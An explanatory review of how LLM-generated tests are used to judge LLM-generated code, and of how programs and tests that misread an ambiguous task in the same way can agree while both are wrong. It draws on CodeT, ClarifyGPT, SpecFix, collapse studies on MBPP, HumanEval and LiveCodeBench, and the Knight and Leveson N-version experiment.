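# When Generated Code and Generated Tests Misread a Task in the Same Way

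## How generated tests are used to judge generated code

Code generation means producing a working program from a description in ordinary language. Large language models do this by sampling, so a model asked twice for the same function will often write two different programs, and one may be right and the other wrong. Programmers usually run tests to find out which is right. The simplest unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program should return, and a program passes if it returns that output.

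A language model can write tests as easily as programs, so it can produce both a program and the tests that check it. This makes checking easy, but the programs and tests may rest on the same understanding of the task. If that understanding is wrong, a program can pass a test that is wrong in the same way. Below, "coder" means the role that writes programs and "tester" means the role that writes tests, whether one model fills both roles or two models split them.

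### Why let a model write the tests

The obvious alternative to generated tests is to use tests that people wrote. Programming benchmarks come with some, and researchers treat these ground-truth tests as the definition of what a program for the task should do. Outside benchmarks, reliable tests are often missing and take a lot of work to build and maintain, as Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) note in *B4*. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) similarly note in *CodeT* that it is unrealistic to expect users of coding assistants such as Copilot to provide tests for every problem they want solved.

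A good check would be very useful. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, one of OpenAI's early Codex models solved 33.5% of the problems with a single sample, but for 77.4% of them at least one of 100 samples was correct. For a large share of the problems, then, the samples included a correct program and the difficulty was finding it.

CodeT uses tests generated by a model to look for a correct program among those the same model generated. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing the task description, the function's header with a placeholder for the body, a comment asking for a check of the function's correctness, and a final line beginning with "assert", the Python keyword for a check. The model completed the text with pairs of inputs and expected outputs. For HumanEval, they drew 100 programs and 100 batches of tests per problem and kept up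 to five tests from each batch, for a maximum of 500 tests per problem. The model did not see the programs when it wrote the tests. The researchers also deleted the worked examples from each description to avoid exposing real test cases, so the model had only the remaining prose and the function header as a guide to what the author meant.

### The passing matrix and two ways to read it

The next step is to run every program on every test. The results fill a table of ones and zeros, the passing matrix, with a row for each program and a column for each test. Chen, Hong and colleagues illustrate it with a toy task, "return the sum of a and b", for which a model has written four programs and five tests:

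| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Programs 1 and 2 are correct, and tests 4 and 5 have wrong expected outputs. A selector is a rule that picks the probably correct programs from the matrix alone, without this information.

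The simplest selector is MaxPass, which picks the program that passes the most tests. If eᵢⱼ is the entry for program i and test j, MaxPass picks the i with the largest row sum, Σⱼ eᵢⱼ. The row sums here are 3, 3, 4 and 2, so MaxPass picks program 3, an incorrect program that scores highest only because of the two bad tests.

CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. Programs 1 and 2 form a group that scores 2 × 3 = 6. Program 3 alone scores 1 × 4 = 4, and program 4 alone scores 1 × 2 = 2. CodeT therefore returns program 1 or program 2, both of which are correct.

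The same thing happened on a real HumanEval problem, where the task is to check whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. One group of 61 programs was correct and passed 218 generated tests. Another group of 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold and passed 226. MaxPass would have chosen from the wrong group, while CodeT compared 61 × 218 = 13,298 with 30 × 226 = 6,780 and chose correctly. The two groups differ only when the largest number in the list equals the threshold, so more tests of that case must have had the wrong expected output than the right one. These tests contained the same mistake as a third of the programs, and CodeT chose correctly only because there were about twice as many correct programs as wrong ones.

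Both rules reward execution agreement, meaning that generated programs pass generated tests or return the same outputs as each other. This is sensible if, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume, programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and incorrect programs are so diverse that two of them will rarely pass the same tests by chance. Correct programs, by contrast, would all behave alike. On HumanEval, their method raised the share of problems solved with one submitted program from 47.0% to 65.8% for the strongest Codex model they tried, so these assumptions must hold often enough to be useful.

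The rule is still used, although those models are long out of date. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses CodeT as a baseline, with up to 500 tests per problem on an extended HumanEval and up to 100 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. Generating tests for LiveCodeBench takes much more compute because its problems are long. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses the rule, using agreement with generated programs to discard invalid tests.

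### Choosing a program and training a model

Generated tests have two main uses. One is to choose among finished candidates, as described above. This does not change the model, so a mistaken choice results in one wrong answer.

The other use of generated tests is to supply a reward in reinforcement learning. A scoring rule gives each of the model's outputs a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward for a program can be the number of generated tests it passes. A mistaken test then does more lasting damage, because it changes what the model writes in the future.

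In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 programs and 16 tests and chose a program by what amounts to MaxPass. They also used a trained tester to supply the reward for another model, and report improvements competitive with those from ground-truth tests. The row sum usually works, they write, because incorrect tests rarely favour incorrect programs, but it can fail when the generated tests are inaccurate, when the possible outputs are binary (so that a wrong program and a wrong test can easily agree by luck), or when the problem's wording is ambiguous. Unlike the other two conditions, ambiguity can cause trouble even when the model is neither weak nor unlucky.

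### A task with two readings

A reading of a task is one specific behaviour that its description can be taken to require. Some descriptions allow several readings. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems for entry-level programmers. Task 294 (MBPP/294) asks for a function that returns the maximum value in a list that may mix integers, decimal numbers and strings. The description does not define "maximum" for such a list. In repeated trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model whose response the paper shows, took it to mean the largest number, but the benchmark's tests require the largest integer.

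In the list ["a", 3, 7.5, 5], the largest number is 7.5 and the largest integer is 5. If a tester working from the same description also takes it to mean the largest number, it writes a test with this list as input and 7.5 as the expected output. The program that returns the largest number then passes, while the intended program, which returns the largest integer, fails.

| Generated test | Program returning the largest number | Program returning the largest integer |
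|---|---|---|
| ["a", 3, 5], expected output 5 | passes | passes |
| ["a", 3, 7.5, 5], expected output 7.5 | passes | fails |
| ["a", 3, 7.5, 5], expected output 5 | fails | passes |

A shared misreading occurs when a program and a test both follow the same unintended reading of the task. It looks the same as correctness in the passing matrix, because a one records only that the program and test agree. Shared misreadings are not isolated cases, as Richter and Papadakis found that models settled on a single wrong behaviour for more than a tenth of MBPP tasks.

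### Three reasons why a wrong program passes

A shared misreading is only one way for a wrong program to get through, and studies of generated tests often measure a mixture.

The test may be too weak to expose the fault. The list ["a", 3, 5] contains no decimal number, so both programs return 5, which is correct under either reading, and the test cannot distinguish them. Such tests are easy to write by accident. MBPP/598 asks whether a number is an Armstrong number, one that equals the sum of its digits each raised to the power of the number of digits, as 153 = 1³ + 5³ + 3³. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) reports that simple but flawed programs often pass this task's tests on small integers but fail on integers of 20 digits. More tests or better-chosen inputs can fix this weakness. The EvalPlus project added tests to the benchmarks themselves, and its extended versions have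 35 times as many tests as the original MBPP and 80 times as many as the original HumanEval.

The tester may instead have copied its expected output from the program. If it sees the code before writing the test, it can work out what the code returns for ["a", 3, 7.5, 5] and write down 7.5 without interpreting the task. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes models misled by buggy code into writing tests that assert its erroneous behaviour. Hiding the code from the tester prevents this.

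The remaining possibility is that the coder and tester independently misread the description in the same way. Hiding the code from the tester does not prevent this, because the tester makes the mistake without seeing the code. More tests from the same tester do not help either if they all follow the same misreading. The wrong program would also pass a hundred more tests that use lists with decimal numbers.

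*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) uses two measurements that help distinguish these cases. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program and the benchmark's reference solution return different outputs. It detects the fault if the faulty program also fails the test and the reference solution passes it. A weak test does not trigger the fault, while a copied or misread test can trigger it without detecting it, because the input is good but the expected output is wrong.

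In one set of experiments, five models wrote tests for faulty programs. Tests that a model wrote after seeing the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. The tests written from the description often had the lowest rates of triggering the faults but the highest rates of detecting them, which suggests that seeing the code harmed the expected outputs rather than the choice of inputs. Both percentages would probably be higher on ordinary faults, because the researchers kept only the faulty program for each task that failed the fewest ground-truth tests. Even without seeing the code, the models missed about three quarters of the faults, and the detection rate doesn't show how many of those misses came from weak tests and how many from shared misreadings.

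### What the ground-truth tests settle

All of these measurements use the ground-truth tests as the standard of correctness. That standard is debatable for MBPP/294, because a person who asked for the maximum value in a mixed list might accept 7.5.

For MBPP, introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python to write a short problem statement, a function that solves it, and three tests. The instructions called for descriptions that a person could turn into code without asking for clarification. Each problem's description, solution and tests therefore came from the same person. A model that writes both the solution and the tests can misread the task the same way in both, but the MBPP participant's reading is correct by definition.

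When Austin and colleagues inspected the 974 problems, they found some that lacked detail or were ambiguous, such as a request to "count the number of squares in a rectangle". In others, the solution did something unexpected, such as converting a decimal number to an integer before returning it, and the tests matched. They edited and pruned a subset by hand, which left 426 problems. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their model's score rose from 63% to 79% after the editing. The gain was not due to clearer wording alone, because they also replaced odd function signatures, but it is large given that the model did not change. Some of the original tests were wrong, and EvalPlus has since removed several such tasks from its extended version.

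More often the tests settle a choice that the description leaves open, such as how to break ties or what to return for an empty list. HumanEval's problem 22 asks for the integers in a mixed list. In Python the truth value True counts as an integer, and the reference solution keeps it. *Replay the Curvature* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, records two compressed versions of the same model handling this differently. Both accounted for Python's rule, but one kept truth values, as the reference solution does, and the other excluded them "to be safe". On the list ["a", 3, True] the first program returns [3, True] and the second returns [3]. The second is wrong by the benchmark's standard, though plenty of programmers would have written it on purpose. In cases like this, "wrong" means that the program does not follow the reading the benchmark's author had in mind.

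## How a model settles an unclear task on one reading

When a task description allows several readings, a program has to follow one of them. A model that writes ten programs for the task could follow several readings, and the user could then tell from the differences that the description was unclear. Often, though, all ten programs behave the same way. If that behaviour is not what the task's author intended, comparing the programs will not reveal the mistake.

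### Kinds of unclear description

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, distinguish three faults. A description is ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, incomplete if it leaves the response to some possible input or situation undefined, and contradictory if some of its statements conflict. They had GPT-4 rewrite benchmark tasks to introduce each fault. Their versions of MBPP/10 show the differences:

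| Version | What the function should do | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Original | get the n smallest items from a dataset | none intended |
| Ambiguous | select the smallest of a data group | "the smallest" could mean one item or several |
| Incomplete | get items from a dataset | no indication of which items or how many |
| Contradictory | get the n smallest items from a dataset, but return one item only | impossible unless n is 1 |

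The categories overlap, because a description that omits something usually allows several readings too. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats omission as one kind of ambiguity and classifies descriptions by the source of the uncertainty. The source can be a single word. If a function should keep the strings that contain a "pattern", that may mean literal text or a formula that matches many strings. It can also be grammar. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", "it" may refer to the sorted list or the original one. A whole phrase can be unclear as well. Removing "duplicate occurrences" from [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] gives [1, 3, 5] if every repeated number goes, and [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] if one copy of each stays. The paper's example of omission asks for the product of "the digits" of a number, which for 3526 is 180 if all digits count and 15 if only odd digits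 do.

In the last example, the original HumanEval task asks for the product of the odd digits, and the rewritten version leaves out "odd". Two readings are possible in principle, but almost any programmer would multiply all the digits and fail the ground-truth tests.

### Disagreement as a warning

Researchers have commonly expected repeated samples to disagree when a task is unclear. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a clear description usually yields programs that differ in their code but behave alike, while an unclear one tends to yield programs that behave differently. Its example is a request to sort a list that doesn't say whether the order should be ascending or descending. A human developer would ask which order the user wanted, but a model usually writes the program without asking.

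To detect disagreement, one runs all the programs on the same set of inputs, T, and puts programs P and P′ in the same group if P(x) = P′(x) for every input x in T. This requires only inputs, whereas CodeT groups programs by which tests they pass and so also needs expected outputs. The choice of inputs matters, because lists without decimal numbers would put programs that follow either reading of MBPP/294 in one group.

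ClarifyGPT, a tool from Mu and colleagues, asks the user questions when programs sampled for the same description give different outputs. It prompts a model for some initial inputs and makes many more through small changes, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. It then samples several programs, runs them on these inputs, and groups the programs whose outputs match. If all the programs fall into one group, ClarifyGPT treats the description as clear and returns one of them. Otherwise, it gives the model one program from each group and prompts it to work out what in the description caused the difference and to write questions for the user. ClarifyGPT adds the questions and answers to the end of the description, and the model writes a final program from the longer text.

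On a hand-checked set of 427 MBPP tasks, this rule flagged 140 as ambiguous. Ten participants answered ClarifyGPT's questions about them, and the share of tasks that GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The participants could see each task's unit tests, so they knew what the task's author wanted, as a real user would. ClarifyGPT asked no questions about the other 287 tasks, whether or not the programs were correct.

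*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, a tool that tries to resolve ambiguity by rewriting the description instead of asking the user. SpecFix samples 20 programs, groups them by behaviour and computes two numbers. One is semantic entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. It is zero when all programs behave alike and grows as they spread over more groups. The other is example consistency, the average share of the description's worked examples that the programs get right.

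If any group of programs passes every example, SpecFix selects the largest such group. Otherwise, it takes a program from the largest group and has the model repair it until it fits the examples. SpecFix then shows the model the selected and rejected programs and asks for a small change to the description that would lead to the selected behaviour. Across three models and two benchmarks, this raised the share of solved tasks by 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points.

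Most of SpecFix's benefit seems to come from improving example consistency. When Jia and colleagues ran it on HumanEval with GPT-4o, improving example consistency alone raised the model's score by 4.2%, compared with 0.9% for reducing entropy alone and 6.8% for doing both.

One of their tasks, for example, asks for a function that deletes "repeating" connections from a graph. This could mean deleting every copy of a repeated connection, or keeping the first copy and deleting the rest. A worked example in the description shows that every copy should be deleted, but all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept the first. Their entropy was zero, so ClarifyGPT's rule would have classed the description as clear. The only sign of the misreading was that the programs failed the worked example.

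### Disagreement as a lower bound on error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out what disagreement can prove. They define a model's incoherence on a task, I, as the probability that two independently sampled programs return different outputs on a randomly drawn input. The error, E, is the probability that one sampled program returns a different output from the reference solution. They prove that

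I ≤ 2E.

Each input has one correct output, so if two programs return different outputs, at least one is wrong. Each program is wrong with probability E, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2E. If the two programs disagree on 30% of inputs, for example, E must be at least 15%.

When the samples never disagree, the bound becomes E ≥ 0, which is true of any probability. I = 0 whether a model always returns the correct output (E = 0) or always returns the same wrong output (E = 1). Disagreement therefore proves that at least one program is wrong, but agreement doesn't show whether the programs are correct.

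The proof also assumes that each input has a single correct output. If the description leaves a convention open, such as whether True counts as an integer, disagreement may mean only that the user should be asked which convention to use.

Agreement among a model's programs can still make it more likely that they are correct. Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Among tasks where a model made some error, its programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. On MBPP tasks with no disagreement, programs returned the wrong output 19% of the time on average, compared with 30% over all tasks. In HumanEval, the figure was about 5%, compared with 10.5%.

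### Ten samples that share a mistake

Richter and Papadakis tested whether unclear descriptions make programs disagree. They used 378 MBPP tasks, 164 HumanEval tasks and 182 LiveCodeBench problems published after 1 January 2025, along with a deliberately unclear version of each. The unclear MBPP tasks came from Larbi and colleagues, and the others came from *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026). Richter and Papadakis sampled Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a value near zero gives almost the same answer every time.

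Their procedure draws one program at a time and runs it on the benchmark's test inputs. It stops if a program's outputs differ from those of the first program, because the model has then produced two behaviours. If k programs in a row behave alike (k was 10 in the main experiments), the task counts as collapsed. Collapse is harmless if the shared behaviour is correct and is called detrimental if it is wrong.

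Ten matching programs do not guarantee that the eleventh will match. Suppose the model departs from the common behaviour with probability ε. The chance of seeing no departure in k samples is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep this chance at or below some small value δ, one needs

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For δ = 0.05 and k = 10, ε is about 0.26. Ten matching samples therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only alternatives that the model produces more than about a quarter of the time. With 25 samples the figure is 11%. Getting it below 1% takes about 300 samples, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for one run through the MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

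Unclear descriptions increased disagreement among the programs on average, by a factor of 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But for at least half of the unclear MBPP tasks, all ten programs still behaved alike. Extra attempts did not help much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 44% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks with one sample, and produced a correct program within 25 samples for only 52%. With the original descriptions, it solved about 80% with one sample.

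Detrimental collapse was common even on the original benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks with detrimental collapse, original descriptions | Effect of unclear descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | about 3% | 1.07 to 3.67 times as many |
| MBPP | 10% to 16% | 1.45 to 5.53 times as many, or 23% to 55% of tasks |
| LiveCodeBench | 18% to 32% | 0.92 to 1.00 times as many |

Detrimental collapse accounts for a large part of the models' failures. On the original MBPP descriptions, GPT-4.1-mini wrote no correct program in ten attempts for about 18% of tasks, and had detrimental collapse on 11%. So in roughly three out of five tasks where every attempt failed, the attempts all failed in the same way. On LiveCodeBench, the proportion was about half.

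The benchmarks' own inputs may make collapse look rarer than it is in practice, where a model usually has to write the inputs too. Richter and Papadakis repeated the grouping for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the unclear tasks with 1,000 generated inputs. Detrimental collapse became slightly more common on most benchmarks, by a factor of up to 1.14, because the generated inputs were worse at separating different wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, detrimental collapse fell by about half. The researchers think this is because the generated inputs better fit the model's understanding of the problem, though a larger set of inputs might also reveal more differences.

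### More samples and higher temperatures

Taking more samples makes it more likely that a rare alternative will appear, and so does raising the temperature. Richter and Papadakis measured both effects for GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives the percentage of tasks with detrimental collapse on the original descriptions:

| Samples | Temperature | MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 24.1 | 12.1 | 73.1 |
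| 5 | 0.8 | 19.6 | 6.7 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 32.4 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 15.1 | 6.1 | 38.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.3 | 3.0 | 30.1 |

The first row is just the failure rate, because a single program can show only one behaviour. Some tasks that seemed to have collapsed after ten samples showed a second behaviour after 25, which took two and a half times the compute. The second behaviour may also be wrong, because any program that behaves differently ends the collapse. Raising the temperature takes no extra compute, but most of its benefit on MBPP and HumanEval had appeared by 0.6.

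Valentin and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4o. Raising the number of programs from 10 to 50 increased the share of faulty MBPP tasks with visible disagreement from 72% to 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased it from 54% to 81%. At the higher settings, about a fifth of the faulty tasks still showed no disagreement.

### Clarification dialogues

Asking the user questions should help when the programs disagree. To measure how much, Richter and Papadakis simulated ClarifyGPT's conversations with GPT-4.1-mini as the coder and a language model with access to the intended behaviour as the user. Whenever the sampled programs behaved differently, the coder asked a question, the user answered, and the coder sampled new programs from the updated description. The dialogue ended when all the programs behaved alike.

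| Unclear tasks | Solved without dialogue (%) | Solved after dialogue (%) | Solved from original description (%) | Wrong program returned without a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 23.0 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 32.3 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2 | 13.8 | 75.8 | 49.7 |
| HumanEval | 71.4 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 31.9 |

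The dialogues almost closed the gap on HumanEval. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, they recovered about 15 of the 39 percentage points the model had lost, even though the user knew the right answer. For 23% of those tasks, the coder never asked a question because its first programs all had the same wrong behaviour.

Sometimes the coder asked about the wrong thing, because its questions come from differences between its own programs. If two programs share a basic mistake and differ only in what they return for an empty list, the question will be about empty lists. The answer removes that difference but not the mistake, so the programs agree and the dialogue ends. The share of ambiguous MBPP tasks on which the programs agreed but were wrong rose from 23.0% before any questions to 37.3% after one question and 48.7% at the end.

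Because a dialogue ends only when the programs agree, every task still unsolved at the end must count as detrimental collapse. The final figure of 48.7% is therefore just the share of tasks that the dialogues failed to solve. A real user might also notice that a question had missed the point and explain what they wanted, which the simulation may not capture.

### How much of this is misreading?

Programs can all be wrong in the same way even when the model has read the task correctly. LiveCodeBench problems are hard, and ten programs may share a faulty algorithm even though the problem statement is clear. Consistent with this, making the descriptions less clear did not increase detrimental collapse on LiveCodeBench.

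Another possible explanation is that the altered LiveCodeBench problems were still fairly clear. Akli and colleagues point out that a LiveCodeBench problem gives much of its information several times, in the prose, the constraints and the sample inputs and outputs, so a model can often recover a missing detail from the other parts. When they deleted one requirement from each description, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Under either explanation, the 18% to 32% is how often a user who relied on agreement would have received a wrong program without warning, not how often models misread these problems.

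The wording of a clear problem can also lead a model to the wrong algorithm. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The correct solution doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path from the starting city. One model subtracted the longest single road instead. When Akli and colleagues deleted the stated upper limit on road lengths, the model wrote a correct program. They think the limit, together with a note about overflow, prompted a memorised but unsuitable solution.

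If this is right, it could explain some shared mistakes, because every sample starts from the same misleading words. But the evidence is fairly weak. Akli and colleagues inferred the causes by reading the programs. Vaguer wording broke about as many LiveCodeBench solutions as it fixed, which could also happen through random variation. They found 33 problems where vaguer wording helped at least two models and harmed none, but with ten models and about a thousand problems, some of these may be coincidences.

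The results for unclear MBPP tasks have a different problem, because the faults are artificial. Larbi and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite the task descriptions, and five researchers reviewed them. The reviewers judged 85% to be natural and 93% to contain the intended fault, and the team corrected the rest by hand. But the tests still require the original behaviour, which nobody could work out from some of the new descriptions. For example, "Get items from a dataset" doesn't indicate that the function should return the n smallest. The contradictory version of MBPP/34 asks for the missing number in a sorted array but adds that the function should always return the first number. A program that follows the added instruction fails the tests.

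The 23% to 55% range is therefore a poor estimate of how often models misread ordinary requests. It is better evidence about the warning signal, because it shows that models often settled on one behaviour even when the description did not make clear which was intended.

For ordinary tasks, the 10% to 16% on the original MBPP is more relevant, but it too has mixed causes, including doubtful tests, arbitrary conventions and real mistakes. A rate of 11% corresponds to about 40 tasks. Richter and Papadakis list twelve original MBPP tasks as examples of unclear descriptions, but they do not establish how many of the others collapsed because of their wording.

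Repeated answers from a model provider's cache could also look like collapse. To reduce this risk, Richter and Papadakis sampled across different sessions and access keys. They also found collapse in Qwen3-32B, an open model.

### Other models and newer evidence

Yang and colleagues studied a wider range of ambiguous descriptions. They took 1,304 tasks from HumanEval and BigCodeBench, a benchmark that uses software libraries more, and wrote four ambiguous versions of each. Six models, released between March 2023 and January 2025, wrote five programs for each description. On the HumanEval tasks, ambiguity raised the share of program pairs that passed different tests from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3.

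This supports the common expectation to some extent, and Yang and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as a sign that a description needs clarifying. But 72% of GPT-4's pairs and 83% of DeepSeek-V3's still passed exactly the same tests. Some of those programs were correct. Others may have failed the same tests with different outputs. This measure counts that as agreement, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher. The results are compatible with those of Richter and Papadakis. In both, ambiguity makes disagreement more likely, but often not likely enough for a few samples to reveal it.

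Asking the model directly whether a description is unclear has not worked well either. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, half of the descriptions in each comparison were ambiguous, and only about half of the ones that models called ambiguous really were. Calling every description ambiguous would have done about as well, and Claude 3.5 came close to doing that. Jia and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o to find and fix ambiguous descriptions without comparing any programs. It rewrote 83% of the MBPP tasks, and the share it solved fell from 78.2% to 76.0%.

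Newer models have replaced the three that Richter and Papadakis tested, so the exact rates they measured may no longer apply. These studies show little sign that better models disagree more when they are wrong. All 25 programs sampled from Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved alike on 53% to 62% of the unclear MBPP tasks, depending on the fault, compared with 24% to 50% for Qwen3-32B. These figures include tasks where the shared behaviour was correct. Valentin and colleagues found that disagreement exposed 69% of the faulty MBPP tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% for Ministral 8B, a much smaller model.

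More capable models are also sensitive to missing information. When Akli and colleagues removed one requirement from each HumanEval description, the solve rates of GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each fell by 9.7 percentage points, a drop similar to that of many smaller models. This experiment used one program per task, so it does not show whether repeated samples would have agreed. A stronger model should solve more of the difficult LiveCodeBench problems and so have fewer shared failures there. Programming skill helps less when the description omits the word "odd", because the model can only guess that the word is missing or ask for clarification.

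## How often independently written programs fail together

Ten programs sampled from one model come from the same training, so it is not surprising that they often share a mistake. Programs by different people, or by different models, are more likely to differ. In the 1980s, software engineers began measuring how much independently written programs differ, because some safety systems depended on those differences.

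### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several programmers or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the output that most of them return. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed this in 1978 by analogy with hardware, where three copies of a component can keep a system working when one copy breaks.

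The benefit depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Suppose each of three versions fails on a fraction p of inputs. The vote goes wrong only if at least two versions fail together. If failures are independent, the probability of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If three versions fail independently, each with probability p = 0.01, their majority vote fails with probability about 0.0003, or about 1/34 as often as a single version. If all three fail on the same 1% of inputs, the vote also fails on 1%, so the two extra programs don't reduce the failure rate.

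Engineers also used agreement between programs as a check. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some researchers proposed testing safety-critical software in a similar way, by running two versions on many inputs and treating an output as correct whenever both returned it. This saved working out the right answers by hand. Execution agreement relies on the same reasoning.

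### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson suspected that people working separately would still make mistakes on the same parts of a problem. They asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a Pascal program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The program takes up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results into a decision. It returns 241 true-or-false values, and Knight and Leveson counted a run as a failure if any value was wrong.

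The students agreed not to discuss the project with each other, and each received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

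The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post comparing this experiment with a recent replication. At least three programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed on two of them.

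One pair of programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Out of a million inputs, Program 25, written at Irvine, failed on 97, and Program 3, written at Virginia, failed on 2,297. If these failures were independent, both programs would be expected to fail on about 0.2 of the same inputs, but they both failed on 94.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Some came from overlooking a geometric case. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. Other faults came from comparing numbers, which the students had to do with a supplied function of limited precision. Four of them used it on the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different answers in borderline cases.

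Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed several ambiguities. The faults were therefore mostly mistakes shared by people who had understood what the program should do.

One objection to the experiment was that most of the students had little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced one, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also shared several faults with other programs. The researchers answered strong criticism from supporters of N-version programming in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only one fairly small program, and they argued that N-version systems may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that such systems are useless.

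### Why separate writers make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, just because some inputs are harder than others. Their argument concerns the inputs to a single program, but it applies equally well to a set of tasks that people or models might misread.

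Let q be the probability that a writer misreads a given task. Two writers who work independently both misread that task with probability q². Over a whole set of tasks, the average probability that both misread is E[q²], where E means the average over tasks. Someone who knew only the average misreading rate, E[q], and assumed independence would predict (E[q])². The difference between the two is

E[q²] − (E[q])² = Var(q),

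the variance of q, which is positive whenever q differs between tasks. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is equally likely to be either, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26 instead of 0.25.

The excess is tiny for the coins because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. It can be much larger for a set of tasks in which most are clear and a few are misleading:

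| Tasks | Probability that one writer misreads the task | Probability that both do | Expected number of tasks that both misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 clear tasks | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| 10 misleading tasks | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| All 100 | 0.108 on average | 0.081 on average | 8.1 |

Squaring the average misreading rate gives 0.108² ≈ 0.012, which would mean that two writers both misread about one task in a hundred. The true rate is seven times as high, and almost all of it comes from the ten misleading tasks. A writer misreads a randomly chosen task 11% of the time, but 75% of the time if another writer has misread it.

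The ten misleading tasks resemble the MBPP tasks with detrimental collapse, because that kind of collapse can hardly happen unless the model usually gets the task wrong.

Voting reduces errors only slightly on such tasks. Eckhardt and Lee show that adding voters reduces errors on inputs where fewer than half of the writers go wrong, and increases them where more than half do. In the example, a single writer misreads 10.8% of tasks, and a vote of three gets 9.8% wrong. If the writers' errors were independent, a vote of three would get only 3.2% wrong. A vote of five gets 9.9% wrong, slightly more than a vote of three.

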